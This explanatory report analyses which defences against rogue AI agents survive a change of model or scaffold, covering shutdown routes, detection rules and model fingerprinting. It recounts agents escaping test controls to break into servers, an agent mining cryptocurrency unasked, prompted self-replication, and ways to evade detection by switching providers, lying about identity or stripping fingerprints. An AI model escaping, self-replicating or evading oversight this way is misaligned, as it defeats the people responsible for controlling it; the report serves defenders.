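# Which countermeasures against rogue AI agents can be evaded by changing the model or the scaffold

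## What is a rogue AI agent made of, and which parts can it replace?

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps and runs outside the control of its developer, its owner or any other responsible person. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent receives a goal and keeps working towards it by browsing the web, running code and sending messages. Companies sell agents for office work and programming, and hobbyists run them at home. Someone is responsible for nearly all of these agents. A rogue agent might be one that escaped from a test, or one that somebody deliberately released and then abandoned.

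Defenders have several ways to stop such an agent. For example, a company can close its account, a security team can write a filter for its traffic, or a hosting firm can turn off its server. Some of these countermeasures work by recognising a particular model or piece of software, and an agent may be able to replace both. In this report, a switch means that an agent replaces its model, the software around it, or both, and keeps running. A countermeasure is switch-sensitive if it mostly stops working after a switch, and switch-resistant if a switch alone does not defeat it, though something else may. Sorting countermeasures this way requires knowing what an agent consists of.

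### The layers of an agent

The first part of a rogue AI agent is its model, a large language model that takes in text and produces text. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. Some developers, called model providers, keep the file private and sell access to the model. Others publish the file so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

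A model on its own does nothing between one question and the next. The scaffold, also called an agent framework or harness, is the software that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, a memory and a loop for taking actions. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the system drafts a plan, picks a tool such as a web browser or a database query, carries out the action, and judges the result before choosing the next step. The system can take dozens of actions in a row this way without human input.

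Thousands of agents may run the same model on the same scaffold. They differ in their identity files, a handful of short text files that contain each agent's instructions, goals and memories. For an agent on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that drew a lot of interest in early 2026, these files total about 50 KB, according to the essay *Personality Self-Replicators*. That is about as much text as a long magazine article.

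The other layers are outside the software. The scaffold needs only a cheap computer, but the model needs a much more powerful one, and somebody has to pay for both. The agent also needs a network connection to reach its tools and, in many cases, its own model.

An agent can completely replace its model and its scaffold. OpenClaw agents can run on any model from any provider, and because their identity files are ordinary text, another scaffold can load them with some adaptation. An agent can also switch servers, network connections and sources of money, but it cannot do without any of the three. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that language models are nearly unique among software in costing real money every time they run, and regards this as the only limit on their copying that is intrinsic to the technology. Theft shifts that cost to the victim but does not remove it. Help Net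 Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes break-ins in which attackers ran AI models on a victim's cloud account, in some cases at a cost of more than $100,000 in a single day.

An agent can rewrite any line of its identity files and still function, but if it loses them all, whatever runs next is a different agent. For a defender's purposes, it is still the same agent if the same goals, memories, accounts and passwords are in use after the model or scaffold changes.

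An agent that switches to a weaker model becomes less capable. In early 2026, *Personality Self-Replicators* assessed that only the most sophisticated models could keep a long-running agent going. How much capability an agent loses by switching therefore depends on which other models are available.

### Two forms, and what each must copy

Agents come in two basic forms. A provider-dependent agent holds no model weights. Its scaffold runs on a small server and sends each query to a model provider, which runs the model and returns the answer. A self-hosted agent runs its model on computers that it or its operator controls.

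| | Provider-dependent agent | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| What a copy must carry | Identity files, about 50 KB | Identity files plus weights, unless it downloads the weights afresh |
| What it must find on arrival | A small server and a working account with a provider | Enough processors and memory to run the model |
| Who can read its queries | The provider | Nobody outside |
| Who can cut off its model | The provider | Whoever can reach the computers |

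The weights are much larger than the identity files. Parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, commonly take two bytes each, so a model with 30 billion of them takes up 60 GB and one with 500 billion takes up 1 TB, about twenty million times the size of the identity files. Developers can also use fewer bytes per number. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot opened for download on 4 November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a file of about 1.56 TB, and CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* reports that running it takes a server with about eight specialised Nvidia processors. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the identity files would upload in a fraction of a second, the 60 GB model in about 13 hours, and Kimi K3.1 Pro in two weeks.

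Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks an agent pushing 100 GB through a company's network at every hop would be very easy to notice.

For open-weight models, though, the size comparison overstates the difficulty. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) notes that a self-copying agent could download its weights again from a public site instead of transferring them. A self-hosted agent then has no more data to transfer than any other agent, and the main obstacle is finding hardware to run the copy. For a closed model, somebody would first have to steal the weights, which is hard for current models, in part because the files are so large and some developers have begun to guard against theft.

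Real systems already combine providers' models with local ones. In November 2026, Google's threat analysts described a criminal framework, found on an exposed server, that was connected to several providers' frontier models and to local models. If its operator had lost access to one provider, they could have switched to another model without building anything new.

### The stock of replacements at the end of 2026

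An agent that lost access to one developer's models would have several others to choose from. The table behind a comparison by the research institute Epoch AI, with data to May 2026, lists at least eleven open-weight models from six developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since then, Moonshot and the French company Mistral have released the weights of large new models in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The total number of capable models depends on how one defines "capable".

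It is harder to say how good open-weight models are, because the estimates measure different things. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models of 2026 had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that the best closed models had already reached. On 3 December, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, or about three months, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, or nearly six.

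The lag between closed and open-weight models looks longer in computer security, the skill that matters most for an agent trying to keep running on other people's machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

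A lag of months can mean a wide gap in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 points on one widely used index and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. It also reports an estimate that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months as the United States restricts their developers' access to chips and American companies make it harder to train on their models' output. CafeF cites a test of professional tasks on which the best closed model completed 12% and the highest-ranked open model it mentions completed 5.4%.

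An agent that moves from the best closed model to the best open one therefore loses some capability, perhaps a good deal on hard tasks, but it can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

Scaffolds are even easier to obtain. By March 2026, people had made 51,000 forks of OpenClaw's code, which are copies they can alter. Most forks of any project differ little from the original, so this count indicates availability rather than variety. But Help Net Security names five different open-source agent frameworks for security testing that attackers have used, and adds that some groups are experimenting with their own scaffolds. Nobody seems to have counted how many agent frameworks exist in total.

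### How far the threat has come

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes between AI agents breaking into systems without permission, breaking out of the environments meant to hold them, and escaping fully, which means they keep running beyond their developer's reach. Agents had already done the first two when he wrote in October, but full escape was still hypothetical.

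The best-known case of agents breaking out of one system and into another dates from July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that they ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. They were rogue in the ordinary sense, since nobody had approved what they did, but their weights never left OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could have cut the power. Hyperdimensional therefore distinguishes rogue agents from "self-sovereign" ones, which pay for their own computing and don't run in any single place where a human can shut them down.

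Those agents ran on closed models, one of them an unreleased prototype. If open-weight models, which anyone can download, stay six to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, they would reach the level of July's closed frontier in early 2027. The prototype may have been ahead of that frontier, in which case open-weight models would take longer to match it.

Laboratories have shown that models can copy themselves when prompted. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models and found that 11 replicated after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Palisade Research, an AI safety group, got models to copy both weights and scaffold to another machine through weaknesses that the researchers had planted there. These results show that models can carry out the steps of replication in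 favourable conditions, but continuing to run afterwards is a separate skill. In 2025, AISI tested models on the component tasks of replication and found that they were good at dealing with sellers of computing power but struggled to keep lasting access to a machine. AISI cautioned that passing every component task would not guarantee that a model could complete the whole process.

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed report of a rogue population sustaining itself in the wild. The closest case is a campaign that the security company Symantec caught in a decoy system over the summer. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes an agent that found exposed AI systems and took them over. It mined cryptocurrency at the victims' expense, searched for more keys and open systems, and could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec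 thought it was designed to sustain itself, but did not say how many systems it had captured. Because people built the agent and stood to profit from it, it is better described as a criminal's tool than as an agent that nobody controls. It also fits neither of the two forms neatly, because it could use its victims' models.

IBTimes UK reports that investigations into November's outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, after the outages had prompted rumours of a superintelligence at work. Still, a quiet population of agents could go unnoticed for a while, because to a hosting company, an OpenClaw-type agent that harms no one looks like any other small web application that sends queries to a model.

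### Capability and inclination

There is much less evidence on whether an agent would copy itself or change its model without being told to than on whether it can. The replication experiments provide almost no evidence of what agents would do on their own, because the researchers told them to replicate, or at least strongly hinted that they should.

In the July incident, the agents went far beyond their task, but they did not try to copy their weights or find other computers to run on, which a system trying to survive a shutdown would be expected to do. Other agents have overstepped for mundane reasons. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports that agents on Tencent's cloud tried to get around a map service's anti-bot protections, apparently to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* summarises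 a more worrying case from a study by researchers with links to Alibaba, in which an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. That agent did acquire resources unasked, but this is a single case from a test.

Hyperdimensional argues that inclination will follow from capability, because an agent with a long-term goal has reason to protect its computing power, money and copies if losing them would make the goal harder to achieve. The argument is plausible, but July's agents had a goal and did not behave that way. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a route that requires less of the agent. Once some agents copy themselves with small changes, those that happen to spread well become common, whatever their goals.

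People can also supply the inclination. An owner can write "keep yourself running" into an identity file in a few seconds, and Hyperdimensional mentions people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release self-sustaining agents. A defence that relies on agents not trying to get around it would fail first against agents like these.

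## How can one tell whether changing model or scaffold defeats a countermeasure?

Every countermeasure acts on some property of an agent, such as a string of text in its traffic or the money in its account. Once a defender knows which property it is, they can work out beforehand what a switch would do:

1. Name the property that the countermeasure detects or removes.
2. Ask whether changing the model, the scaffold or both changes that property.
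3. Ask whether the agent can still function without it.

A countermeasure is switch-sensitive if changing the model or scaffold changes the property it relies on, and switch-resistant otherwise. Switch-resistance is more useful when the agent needs that property to function, because an agent that loses something it needs has to find a replacement or stop. If the agent merely happens to have the property, it can drop it at any time without changing its model or scaffold.

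### Two worked examples

A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Security software can compare the hash of every file on a computer with a blocklist of known bad ones. Suppose a defender lists the hashes of one scaffold's program files and one model's weights. This blocklist depends on one property, the exact contents of those files. Switching to another scaffold or model changes that property because the files are different, and the agent works just as well afterwards, so the blocklist is switch-sensitive. It is also easy to defeat without a switch, because changing a single bit of a file changes its hash.

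Suppose a hosting company cuts the power to the server on which a self-hosted agent runs. This countermeasure relies on the agent's need for a working computer. Every model and scaffold needs one, so the agent stops, and changing the model or scaffold would not keep it running.

The wording of the property matters, though, because the company has cut power to one particular server, while the agent only needs power at some server. If the agent had already copied itself to another machine, the copy would keep running with the same model and scaffold. Cutting the power is therefore switch-resistant, but it ends the agent only if every copy loses power.

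Turning off a provider-dependent agent's own small server has the same effect. If the provider stops answering instead, the agent loses access to one company's models and can switch to another's.

### The Pyramid of Pain

Computer security has had a similar way of comparing defences for over a decade. In February 2013, the security company Mandiant published a report on a Chinese espionage group, with long appendices of technical traces the group had left. David Bianco, a security specialist, noticed that defenders were focusing on the list of domain names and paying little attention to the data on how the group's tools behaved. His blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks the signs of an intruder by how much trouble defenders cause the intruder by detecting and blocking them.

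File hashes are at the bottom. IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet, come next, followed by domain names, which an attacker has to register and usually pay for. The middle level consists of distinctive traces in network traffic or on a computer, such as an odd spelling in the label that a program sends to websites. Tools come next, and blocking one makes more work for the attacker, who has to find or write another and learn to use it. Behaviour is at the top. A defender at this level detects, for example, the theft of login credentials rather than the particular program that steals them. Bianco thought an attacker who met this kind of detection everywhere would have to give up or start from scratch.

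The table below combines his levels with rough times from *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026), a paper on automating the design of detection rules. The last column shows how the question about switching applies to a rogue AI agent.

| Sign of an intruder | Estimated time to change it | Does a switch change it? |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Under an hour | Yes, for the files of the old model or scaffold |
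| IP addresses | One to two days | Not the agent's own address |
| Domain names | Minutes | Not the agent's own domains |
| Traces in network traffic | Days | Often, if they come from the scaffold or the provider |
| Traces on the computer | Days to weeks | Often, if they come from the scaffold |
| Tools | Weeks | Yes for the scaffold, no for separate hacking tools |
| Behaviour | Months | Partly |

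The times are only a guide, and they contradict the Pyramid in one case. Domain names take minutes to change and IP addresses take days, but Bianco considered domain names slightly harder to change.

The last column doesn't follow the order of the Pyramid, because the Pyramid measures how hard it is to change something by any means, while the test covers only changes of model or scaffold. For example, IP addresses are near the bottom because an attacker can easily get a new one, but installing a different model does not change the server's address. Blocking an agent's IP address is therefore switch-resistant but still a weak defence.

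### What carries over to AI agents

The Pyramid's main advice, to look for whatever the attacker finds hardest to change, also applies to rogue agents. Bianco (2014), in slides also titled *The Pyramid of Pain*, described a security team that kept encountering the same attack tool for more than a year. The attackers could easily replace the part that handled network traffic, but the part behind it always stayed the same. Once the team realised that a distinctive "keep-alive" function belonged to the unchanging part, they could detect the tool reliably. A defender who expects an agent to switch models or scaffolds should likewise look for a trait that comes from a part the switch leaves alone.

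The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group at the American non-profit MITRE, has since refined the upper levels. It released its method, Summiting the Pyramid, in 2023 (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, *Summiting the Pyramid*, 2024). The method separates behaviour that appears in only some ways of carrying out a technique from behaviour that every way requires. This is close to asking whether an agent can function without the property.

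The Center also scores detection rules that require several conditions at once, and such a rule scores only as high as its weakest condition. In the Center's example, a rule looks for a program's file name together with certain commands, and because anyone can rename a file, the whole rule gets the lowest score. The same would happen to a rule that flagged a server only if it ran OpenClaw and sent frequent queries to a model provider. After a change of scaffold, the server would still send the queries, but the rule would no longer flag it.

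The more robust signs, towards the top of the Pyramid, usually produce more false alarms (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023, *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*). A hash matches one file and practically nothing else, while a broad pattern of behaviour may also match harmless software. The problem is likely to be worse for AI agents, because every legitimate agent also needs what every rogue agent needs, such as a computer, a model and money.

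Countermeasures that a change of model or scaffold would defeat are still worth having, because an attacker may not make the change. Paine and colleagues note that attackers often change the easily changed signs of an attack between campaigns, but nothing guarantees it. If an attacker leaves one unchanged, a defender who didn't block it has missed a chance to stop the attack. For example, British defenders shared a short list of hashes, email subject lines, IP addresses and domain names to use against APT33, a state-sponsored group. Paine and colleagues still judged the list effective, even though nearly everything on it was easy to change.

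### What does not carry over

These changes now take less effort, especially at the bottom of the pyramid. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* (2026) argues that attackers with AI can now change their scripts, domains and fake sign-in pages so fast that lists of hashes and addresses go out of date before anyone can use them. Higher up, the estimate that a new tool takes weeks assumes that people must find, test and learn it. An agent can replace its scaffold by installing another open-source one and adapting some text files, which probably takes far less time.

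A deeper problem is that the change at the top of the Pyramid, supposedly the hardest for an attacker, may require nothing more of an AI agent than a new account with a provider. Bianco's slides describe behaviour as the expression of the attacker's training, and retraining as probably the hardest thing to do even once. That is true of a team of human hackers. An AI agent's behaviour also comes from its training, but that training is in the weights, and the agent can switch to a model that somebody else has trained.

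Switching models is unlikely to change all of an agent's behaviour. Some of it is habit, such as the order in which a model tries things or the way it words its messages. Another model may well have different habits, although notes in the identity files can carry some old ones over. But an agent that wants a second server has to obtain one whatever model it uses, and a provider-dependent agent has to send queries. Detection based on habit is therefore likely to be switch-sensitive, and detection based on necessity switch-resistant, although both belong to the top level of the Pyramid.

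In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, Bianco argues that the Pyramid still applies to AI attackers, and that defenders may be able to intercept AI agents more reliably than humans because the agents follow more predictable patterns based on their training. But he also notes that attackers can choose among many models, including ones without safety training. If the patterns come from the training, a defender who has studied one model may know much less about the next.

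It is also unclear which behaviour a defender should look for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity with ATT&CK, MITRE's standard catalogue of attack techniques. The most dangerous user, who was behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of users whom Anthropic rated as a medium risk. This user differed in having a scaffold that let the model link the stages of an attack by itself, which the catalogue had no entry for. Recognising this one scaffold would be a switch-sensitive defence. Detecting that something is linking the stages of an attack at machine speed should still work after a change of scaffold, though it would require a new kind of rule.

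### Four routes to shutdown

*Personality Self-Replicators*, published in March 2026, is one of the few discussions of how to shut down agents of this kind. It lists four ways to do so, through hosting companies, model providers, funding and security flaws in agent frameworks. The essay doesn't sort them by whether they still work after an agent changes its model or scaffold, but they are fairly easy to sort using the test.

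Hosting companies can shut down the server an agent runs on. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that this will work well if the agent is visible on the open web and uses an ordinary host, and less well if it hides or runs on a system spread over many machines. Neither obstacle depends on the model or the scaffold, so changing them would not defeat this countermeasure.

Funding is similar, because a new model can use the old wallet but can lose it just as easily. A cheaper model would make the money last longer, but the agent would still need some. Cryptocurrency is a bigger difficulty than a change of model. Payment companies can easily block a credit card, but the essay leaves open how anyone would fully shut down a cryptocurrency token, and suggests that agents might move to new tokens faster than the old ones disappeared. A commenter replied that nobody can shut tokens down, but that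 they are traceable by design and an agent would find them very hard to launder.

Exploiting security flaws is a countermeasure that depends on the scaffold. If defenders find a flaw in a framework, they may be able to disable the agents that run on it. An agent can evade this by moving to a framework without the flaw, but not by changing only its model. An ordinary update might also remove the flaw, and the essay notes that developers were patching their frameworks quickly. The essay's recommendations leave out this countermeasure and cover hosts, providers and financial services, which it calls the three most important approaches.

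Model providers could add precautions that stop their models from taking part in OpenClaw-type activity, such as standing instructions to watch for it. According to the essay, this only "partially works", because such agents can switch to any model and any provider.

How much switching weakens a countermeasure depends on how many good alternatives an agent has. In the comments, one reader argued that nobody could shut down an agent at the provider if it could move between providers or fall back on a local open-weight model, and that a sufficiently diverse population of such agents would make a coordinated shutdown very hard. The author agreed about a diverse population, but did not expect the first wave of rogue agents to be diverse. As far as the author knew, open models were still bad at long tasks, so the first rogue agents would depend on a handful of companies, which would have "a very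 powerful point of intervention".

That answer was reasonable in March, but the reason given for expecting a uniform first wave is now much weaker. Another commenter guessed that open models would match the March frontier within six to nine months, or between September and December 2026. That guess looks about right on general benchmarks. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model in early December was about three months behind the closed frontier, which puts it well past the March level. However, benchmark scores don't prove that it can keep an agent going for weeks.

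Whether changing models defeats a countermeasure can also depend on how many companies take part. If one company refuses to serve an agent, the agent can switch to another provider. If every company refused, the agent would be left with models it can run without a provider, and it would need hardware to run them.

### Resistant does not mean unbeatable

An agent can still escape a switch-resistant countermeasure by having copies elsewhere, getting help from people or acting before anyone responds. Bianco thinks that AI attackers have cut the time available for a response from days or hours to minutes. If a hosting company takes a day to answer a complaint, the agent may already have left.

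*Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a useful precedent, the malicious program Emotet. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests. Rewriting Emotet's code could not have protected a server the police had already taken, so in this report's terms the operation was about as resistant as a countermeasure can be, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

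### Would a rogue agent want to switch?

An agent that can switch models may have good reason not to. Suppose a model acquires an unintended goal during training, and an agent running on it pursues that goal. The goal is in the weights, so a new model would have the same identity files, passwords and money, but because it was trained differently, it may use them for something else. Switching could therefore be as bad for the original goal as a shutdown.

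The agent could write down its goal for the next model to read, but whether this works depends on that model, because text does not fully determine what a model does. One commenter on the essay said that Claude, Anthropic's model, has a fairly limited range of characters whatever instructions it receives. Another, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, found it rather passive and attributed this largely to the underlying model's training. This commenter thought the agent would have failed even if they had deliberately set it up to do harm and keep itself running, because the model was not inclined to do such things. They expected this protection to disappear with open-weight models, since people can remove the safety training.

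Three kinds of agent therefore have quite different reasons to switch:

- **Goals in the weights.** This agent can change its scaffold freely but risks its goal whenever it changes its model. It might still do so if the alternative were a shutdown, since a new model that shared the goal in part would be better than none. If its weights are closed and it hasn't stolen them, they exist only on the provider's computers, and a block there may do more damage than the test suggests.
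- **Goals in text files.** If somebody has written "keep yourself running" into the identity files, any model that is capable enough and willing to follow the instruction will do. This agent loses little by switching, apart from some capability if the new model is weaker.
- **No goal that matters to the outcome.** This is the case of a self-copying lineage selected only for spreading.

For the last kind, it matters little whether any agent wants to switch. A change can be as small as one line that a model adds to its own files. If that line happens to make the agent try another provider when the first stops responding, the agent's copies will survive blocks that stop the others. The lineage may lose its original goal but will keep spreading.

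## Can rogue agents be found by the identity of their weights or the style of their output?

A defender can often identify which model an agent runs, sometimes very accurately. Knowing the model seldom shows that the agent is rogue, because lawful agents run the same models. A rogue agent that switches to another model will also no longer match the earlier identification. Identifying the model helps most when nobody outside the developer should have it.

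The methods use different evidence, such as the weight file, the model's answers to questions, or the agent's text and actions. With any of them, the model being examined may be an exact copy of a known model, a modified version of it, or a different model. Modified versions are common because people alter open-weight models for ordinary reasons, such as making them smaller or training them on a company's documents.

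### Hashes of weight files

File hashes, the short codes that blocklists use, also work on weight files. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same modern cryptographic hash, so if the hash of a 1 TB file on a suspect server matches the hash of a published model, the files are identical.

A hash can't show that two files are similar, though, because even a slightly altered file has an unrelated hash, and routine compression changes nearly every number in a weight file. As *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) explains, quantization compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Eight bits allow only 256 values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, the gap between neighbours is about 0.008, and a parameter of 0.4137 becomes 0.4118, the nearest value. The compressed model usually behaves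 much like the original, but its file is a quarter of the size and has a new hash. Pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, also alters the weights, according to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), and so does any further training.

A blocklist of hashes therefore catches only exact copies. Defenders could add the hashes of popular compressed versions, but they cannot list versions made privately. Defenders also need access to the weight file. A hosting company could search its own disks if the customer hasn't encrypted them, and police could search a seized machine. A provider-dependent agent has no weight file on its server.

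### Fingerprints taken from the weights

Researchers have looked for traits of a model, called fingerprints, that stay roughly the same when its file changes. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes white-box fingerprints, which use the weights or other internal information, from black-box fingerprints, which use only the model's answers to queries.

White-box fingerprints are the more reliable kind. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) suggests that this is because models have so many parameters. Separately trained models end up with very different weights, whereas a modified version usually keeps much of its parent's.

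*SELF* (2025) computes its fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues, numbers that summarise a matrix of weights. The test used 65 models descended from seven open base models. At a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated models, SELF identified 97.9% of the descendants. HuRef-ICS, an older method based on weights, identified 88.8%. REEF, which compares the signals inside a model as it processes text, identified 62.7%.

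All three methods failed on one model. Its maker had blended in only a small share of another model's weights, so whether it counts as a copy is debatable. A bigger concern is that the result may not carry over exactly to the strongest open-weight models, which are hundreds of times larger than the base models tested (1.1 to 14 billion parameters).

These methods work better than hashing when somebody has modified the model, but the defender still needs the weight file or access to the running model's internals.

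### Identifying a model by asking it questions

Many defenders will never see an agent's weights, but some can question its model. *LLMmap* (2024), by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, introduced a way to identify a model from its answers. It sends a few carefully chosen questions to an application, and a trained classifier compares the answers with those of known models.

Newer methods identify unaltered models very accurately. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) tells models apart by their answers to multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. When asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue. One question cannot separate 25 models, but the evidence from several questions multiplies. If one model picks red 90% of the time and another 10%, a single "red" favours the first by 9 to 1, and three answers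 with the same ratio favour it by 729 to 1. With ten questions, CAPTA identified the right model out of 25 in 99% of trials. When models were asked directly what they were, only 8% of their answers were correct.

Yan and colleagues present their test as a risk to users of agents, because a hostile website could use it to choose an attack that suits the model. A defender who runs a website or an online service could also use it. The test still worked when the scaffold changed. Across 28 combinations of four scaffolds and seven models, it was right 94.1% of the time after ten answers and 99.7% after thirty, using the same reference data for every scaffold. Accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 on OpenClaw, at 67.1% after ten answers, possibly because OpenClaw adds a warning about untrusted content that shifts the model's choices.

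Results are far worse for modified models. Shao and colleagues tested five black-box methods on LeaFBench, a collection of 149 models that includes fine-tuned, merged and otherwise altered versions of seven base models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the methods linked between 23% and 37% of the related models to their source. LLMmap linked 25%. Their own method, ZeroPrint, did best at 37%. It changes a few words in a question and measures how the model's answer shifts. *SetPrint* (2026) also compares models' reactions to small changes, and reports better results than the other black-box methods it tested that need no training. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) retested LLMmap and found that it ranked the true source first for only 5 of 22 suspect models.

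These figures are so far from CAPTA's 99% because they measure a different task. CAPTA identifies the exact model, while these fingerprints trace a model's descent, and a defender has to choose between the two because they conflict to some extent. CAPTA picks up small differences, which lets it tell Grok 4.5 from Grok 4.6, but Yan and colleagues note that it may treat a fine-tuned variant as a different model for the same reason. A fingerprint meant for tracing descent has to ignore small differences. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that such fingerprints are designed to stay stable under fine-tuning, and cites earlier work in which they failed to detect that a provider had substituted a quantized model.

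Very high accuracies are also somewhat doubtful until someone has reproduced them on new data. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test for identifying related models that was perfect during development. On held-out data, the test could be applied to only half the cases, and it recognised only half of the related pairs among those.

If an agent switches to a well-known model, CAPTA can still identify the new one. Adding a model to CAPTA's reference data costs about $5 to $17, so defenders can keep up with public releases, but they cannot add a version that someone has modified privately. CAPTA can flag such a model as unknown, but not always. With 20 models in its reference data and five outside it, CAPTA recognised about 90% of the outside models as unknown, while wrongly labelling about 5% of the included ones as unknown.

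### Recognising a model from what the agent does

A company under attack usually cannot query the attacker's model, so it has only the requests that reach its servers and whatever text the agent writes there. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had agents attack decoy services to test how well this evidence identifies the model. On two of the decoys, they named the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of the attacks.

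Most of that success came from agents stating which model they were when a service required it. Writing style alone gave the right answer in 36% to 54% of the attacks, compared with the 7% expected from guessing. The stated names were surprisingly useful, given that Yan and colleagues found self-reports nearly worthless. This may be because an agent can often find its model's name in the scaffold's settings, while a model queried on its own has to guess.

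A defender can use the stated names without an earlier sample of the model, which every fingerprint requires. But an agent can lie about its name. In a smaller test with six models, agents that were told to give a false name nearly always did, though their writing style still identified the right model in about three-quarters of those attacks.

Changing the scaffold made little difference to style. When Pasquini and colleagues tested their classifier on a scaffold it had never seen, its accuracy fell by at most four percentage points. They also identified the scaffold itself in 92% of a separate set of attacks by agents on four scaffolds.

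Other kinds of behaviour depend more on the scaffold. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent six small programming tasks and recorded how it checked its work, recovered from errors and handled conflicting instructions. They identified the model from a list of 24 with 91% to 99% accuracy, but only after collecting separate reference data for each of three scaffolds. Accuracy fell to about 80% when the test included models not on the list, compared with 50% for guessing. The method in *Known By Their Actions* (2026) needs less cooperation from the agent, because a website records what a browsing agent does on the page. Its best score across 14 models was 96%, on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications.

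All of these results come from agents that researchers set up themselves. A rogue agent with months of notes in its identity files might write and act differently from a new one on the same model.

### Planted fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can also mark a model deliberately, for example by training it to give a particular response to a secret query. The developer can later send that query to a suspect system and check for the response. This requires the ability to query the system, but not access to its weights.

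Planted fingerprints can survive ordinary changes to a model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* reports that its fingerprints remained effective after quantization and that most models kept them after further training. But in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), two earlier kinds of planted fingerprint mostly disappeared after fine-tuning on French conversations. The paper's new kind, a statistical pattern in the model's answers on chosen subjects, survived every change tested.

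Fingerprints survive accidental damage more easily than deliberate attempts to remove them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten black-box schemes, most of them planted, against an attacker who holds the weights and wants to avoid recognition while keeping the model useful. The attacks defeated eight schemes completely, a ninth in 94% of attempts, and the tenth, a watermark that appears only on certain subjects, in 65%. Whoever controls a self-hosted agent is in the same position as this attacker, so the absence of a planted fingerprint is only weak evidence that the agent runs on a different model, though its presence is still good evidence of which model it is.

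Text watermarks put a statistical signal into everything a model writes. In a common design, a secret key marks about half of the possible next words as favoured at each step, and the software that runs the model makes those words slightly more likely to be chosen. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A 200-word text without the watermark would contain about 100 of them by chance, and fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more.

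The main difficulty with using watermarks to find rogue agents is that the person running an open-weight model often decides whether to apply one. A provider, by contrast, can watermark everything its models write. Yan and colleagues point out that an online service cannot require watermarks, because it doesn't control how developers train or release their models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues note in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* that nobody can add a signal to copies that people have already downloaded. Agents also do much of their work through commands rather than prose, and Wang and colleagues observe that a watermark in the text may disappear when a response becomes a command to a tool. Researchers have begun to watermark an agent's choice of actions instead, but someone still has to apply that watermark.

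The table compares the methods on the three cases.

| Method | What the defender needs | Exact copy | Modified version | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight file | The file | Certain match | No match | No match |
| Fingerprint from the weights | The file or a view inside the running model | Match | Usually a match | No match |
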